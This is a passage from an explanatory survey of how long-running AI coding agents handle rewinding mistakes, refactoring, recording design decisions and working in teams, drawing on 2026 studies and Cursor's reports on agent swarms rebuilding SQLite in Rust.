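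Programmers use Git, a tool that records successive versions of a project, to undo changes. *AgentRewind* (2026) automates this for agents by saving the project folder after every step. When the agent rewinds to an earlier step, the system deletes files the agent has created since then and restores those the agent has changed or deleted. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) trains a model to abandon an unproductive approach, write down what it learned, and return to an earlier state with those notes. Without them, the model might well forget why the approach failed and try it again.

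*Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that this kind of saved version generally leaves out running services, installed software and files elsewhere on the computer, so rewinding the folder doesn't restore them. In the shop, an agent could restore the code from before the first change, but orders placed since then would still have no currency, and the owner would lose the tax feature, which worked. Going back therefore works best soon after a mistake, before anyone has built on it.

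It's hard to compare how well agents recover from errors, because each normally makes different ones. *SecondChance* (2026) restores a system to its state just after a known error, so that every model starts from the same problem.

### Scheduled refactoring

Orlanski and colleagues found that asking for cleaner code at the start doesn't stop it from getting worse. A team might therefore schedule regular refactoring sessions, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) tested how well an agent refactors, in 49,240 runs on C++, Java and Python code. On its own, the agent mostly made cosmetic edits. When it could consult a tool that scores code health, the share of runs that improved the score rose by 34 to 39 percentage points.

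But the same score both guided the agent and measured its success. The feedback also made each session use three to five times as many tokens. The guided agent's mistakes were more often errors of meaning, where the code runs but does the wrong thing, and a project without good tests is most likely to miss these.

Cleaning up code may use more tokens than it saves. If a clean-up used as many tokens as three ordinary tasks, and each later task then used 7% fewer, as in the experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt, it would take 43 tasks to recover the tokens spent. Sagenschneider's attempts to improve a program's structure mostly made its cumulative score worse. Neither result rules out large benefits in a codebase that has become nearly unworkable, which is when human teams usually refactor.

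Frequent refactoring seems to add little. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), a model repeatedly tried to make code easier to read. Its first pass on code with meaningless names left only 31% of the lines unchanged, but after the second pass it changed at most 5% per pass. Agents showed less restraint in *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), where a user kept asking for refactoring. On one set of programs, GPT-5.5 moved code into new functions over 200 times as often as it merged functions back together, and agents sometimes undid and then redid their own work. Telling an agent to refactor after every change could therefore make a program more complicated. None of these experiments alternated refactoring with new requests, as a real project would.

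### Writing down requirements and decisions

A written record of why the code looks as it does could help an agent starting a fresh session. Many teams keep architecture decision records, short documents that each describe a decision, its background and its consequences. *Lore* (2026) points out that these often go out of date, because somebody has to update them separately from the code. They also rarely cover small choices, such as why one function handles errors in a certain way. *Lore* proposes storing such reasons in each commit's message. Each change then has a place for its explanation, though an agent still has to find the right message and check that no later decision has replaced it.

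In the closest thing to a controlled test, Wang and colleagues found that giving agents a correct list of requirements made their deliveries only slightly more complete. A record kept in practice might help even less, because agents in the same study did badly when they had to write such lists themselves.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a more direct test on a project that has used a persistent memory for months. The researchers would stop showing the agent its stored decisions for 14 days and count how often it starts to rebuild something that already exists. They committed to this plan in August 2026, before running the test. The test covers only one project, and the work may differ between the periods with and without the stored decisions, so even a clear result would need repeating on other projects.

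### Teams of agents

Splitting a project among many agents means none of them has to keep track of all of it, but their changes can conflict. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes how Cursor first organised the agents that built its web browser. All had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. They often left it locked afterwards, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Even without the locks, the agents stuck to small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for the difficult parts.

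Separate roles worked better. Planners divided the goal into tasks, and each worker completed one task without handling the rest. Cursor also tried an "integrator" that checked and combined everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it.

Cursor also found that requiring every commit to be free of errors could stop the whole project. According to Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, many agents would abandon their own tasks to fix a single typo and get in each other's way. Cursor decided to tolerate some errors, which other agents soon fixed, and suggests a final round of repairs before release. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant, as the repair model predicts when repairs keep up with new faults, but gives no figures. Constant repair didn't fix the poor design of the first version of the browser, whose architecture couldn't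 grow into a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions for this.

Cursor later compared its old and new systems by having each rebuild the SQLite database program in Rust from its 835-page manual. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports results for four combinations of models. After four hours, the new system's databases passed 73% to 85% of a hidden set of tests, compared with 11% to 77% for the old system's. All the new system's versions eventually passed every test. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, the old system also passed every test, but it used 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new one.

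Several of the new system's features target the ways errors spread. Agents write design decisions in shared documents, and the compiler checks the code's references to them. When a file grows too large, a separate agent splits it up. Cursor had also noticed that agents avoided changing core code even when it needed changing, so an agent may now break other code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. The resulting compiler errors show other agents which code to update. In the shop, this would have made it easier to replace the address rule with a stored currency.

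The new system also uses several reviewers with different information or models, which Lin suspects contributed a lot to the quality of the results. But adding reviewers helps only if they notice different faults, so the reviews in BOBA-Bench are a reason for caution.

Cursor introduced these features together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells coding agents. The new runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565, depending on the models. The agents had the whole goal from the start, in the manual, so they never had to extend a finished database to meet a new request. Giving both Fable 5 versions the same series of new requests would show whether the shorter one is easier to change.
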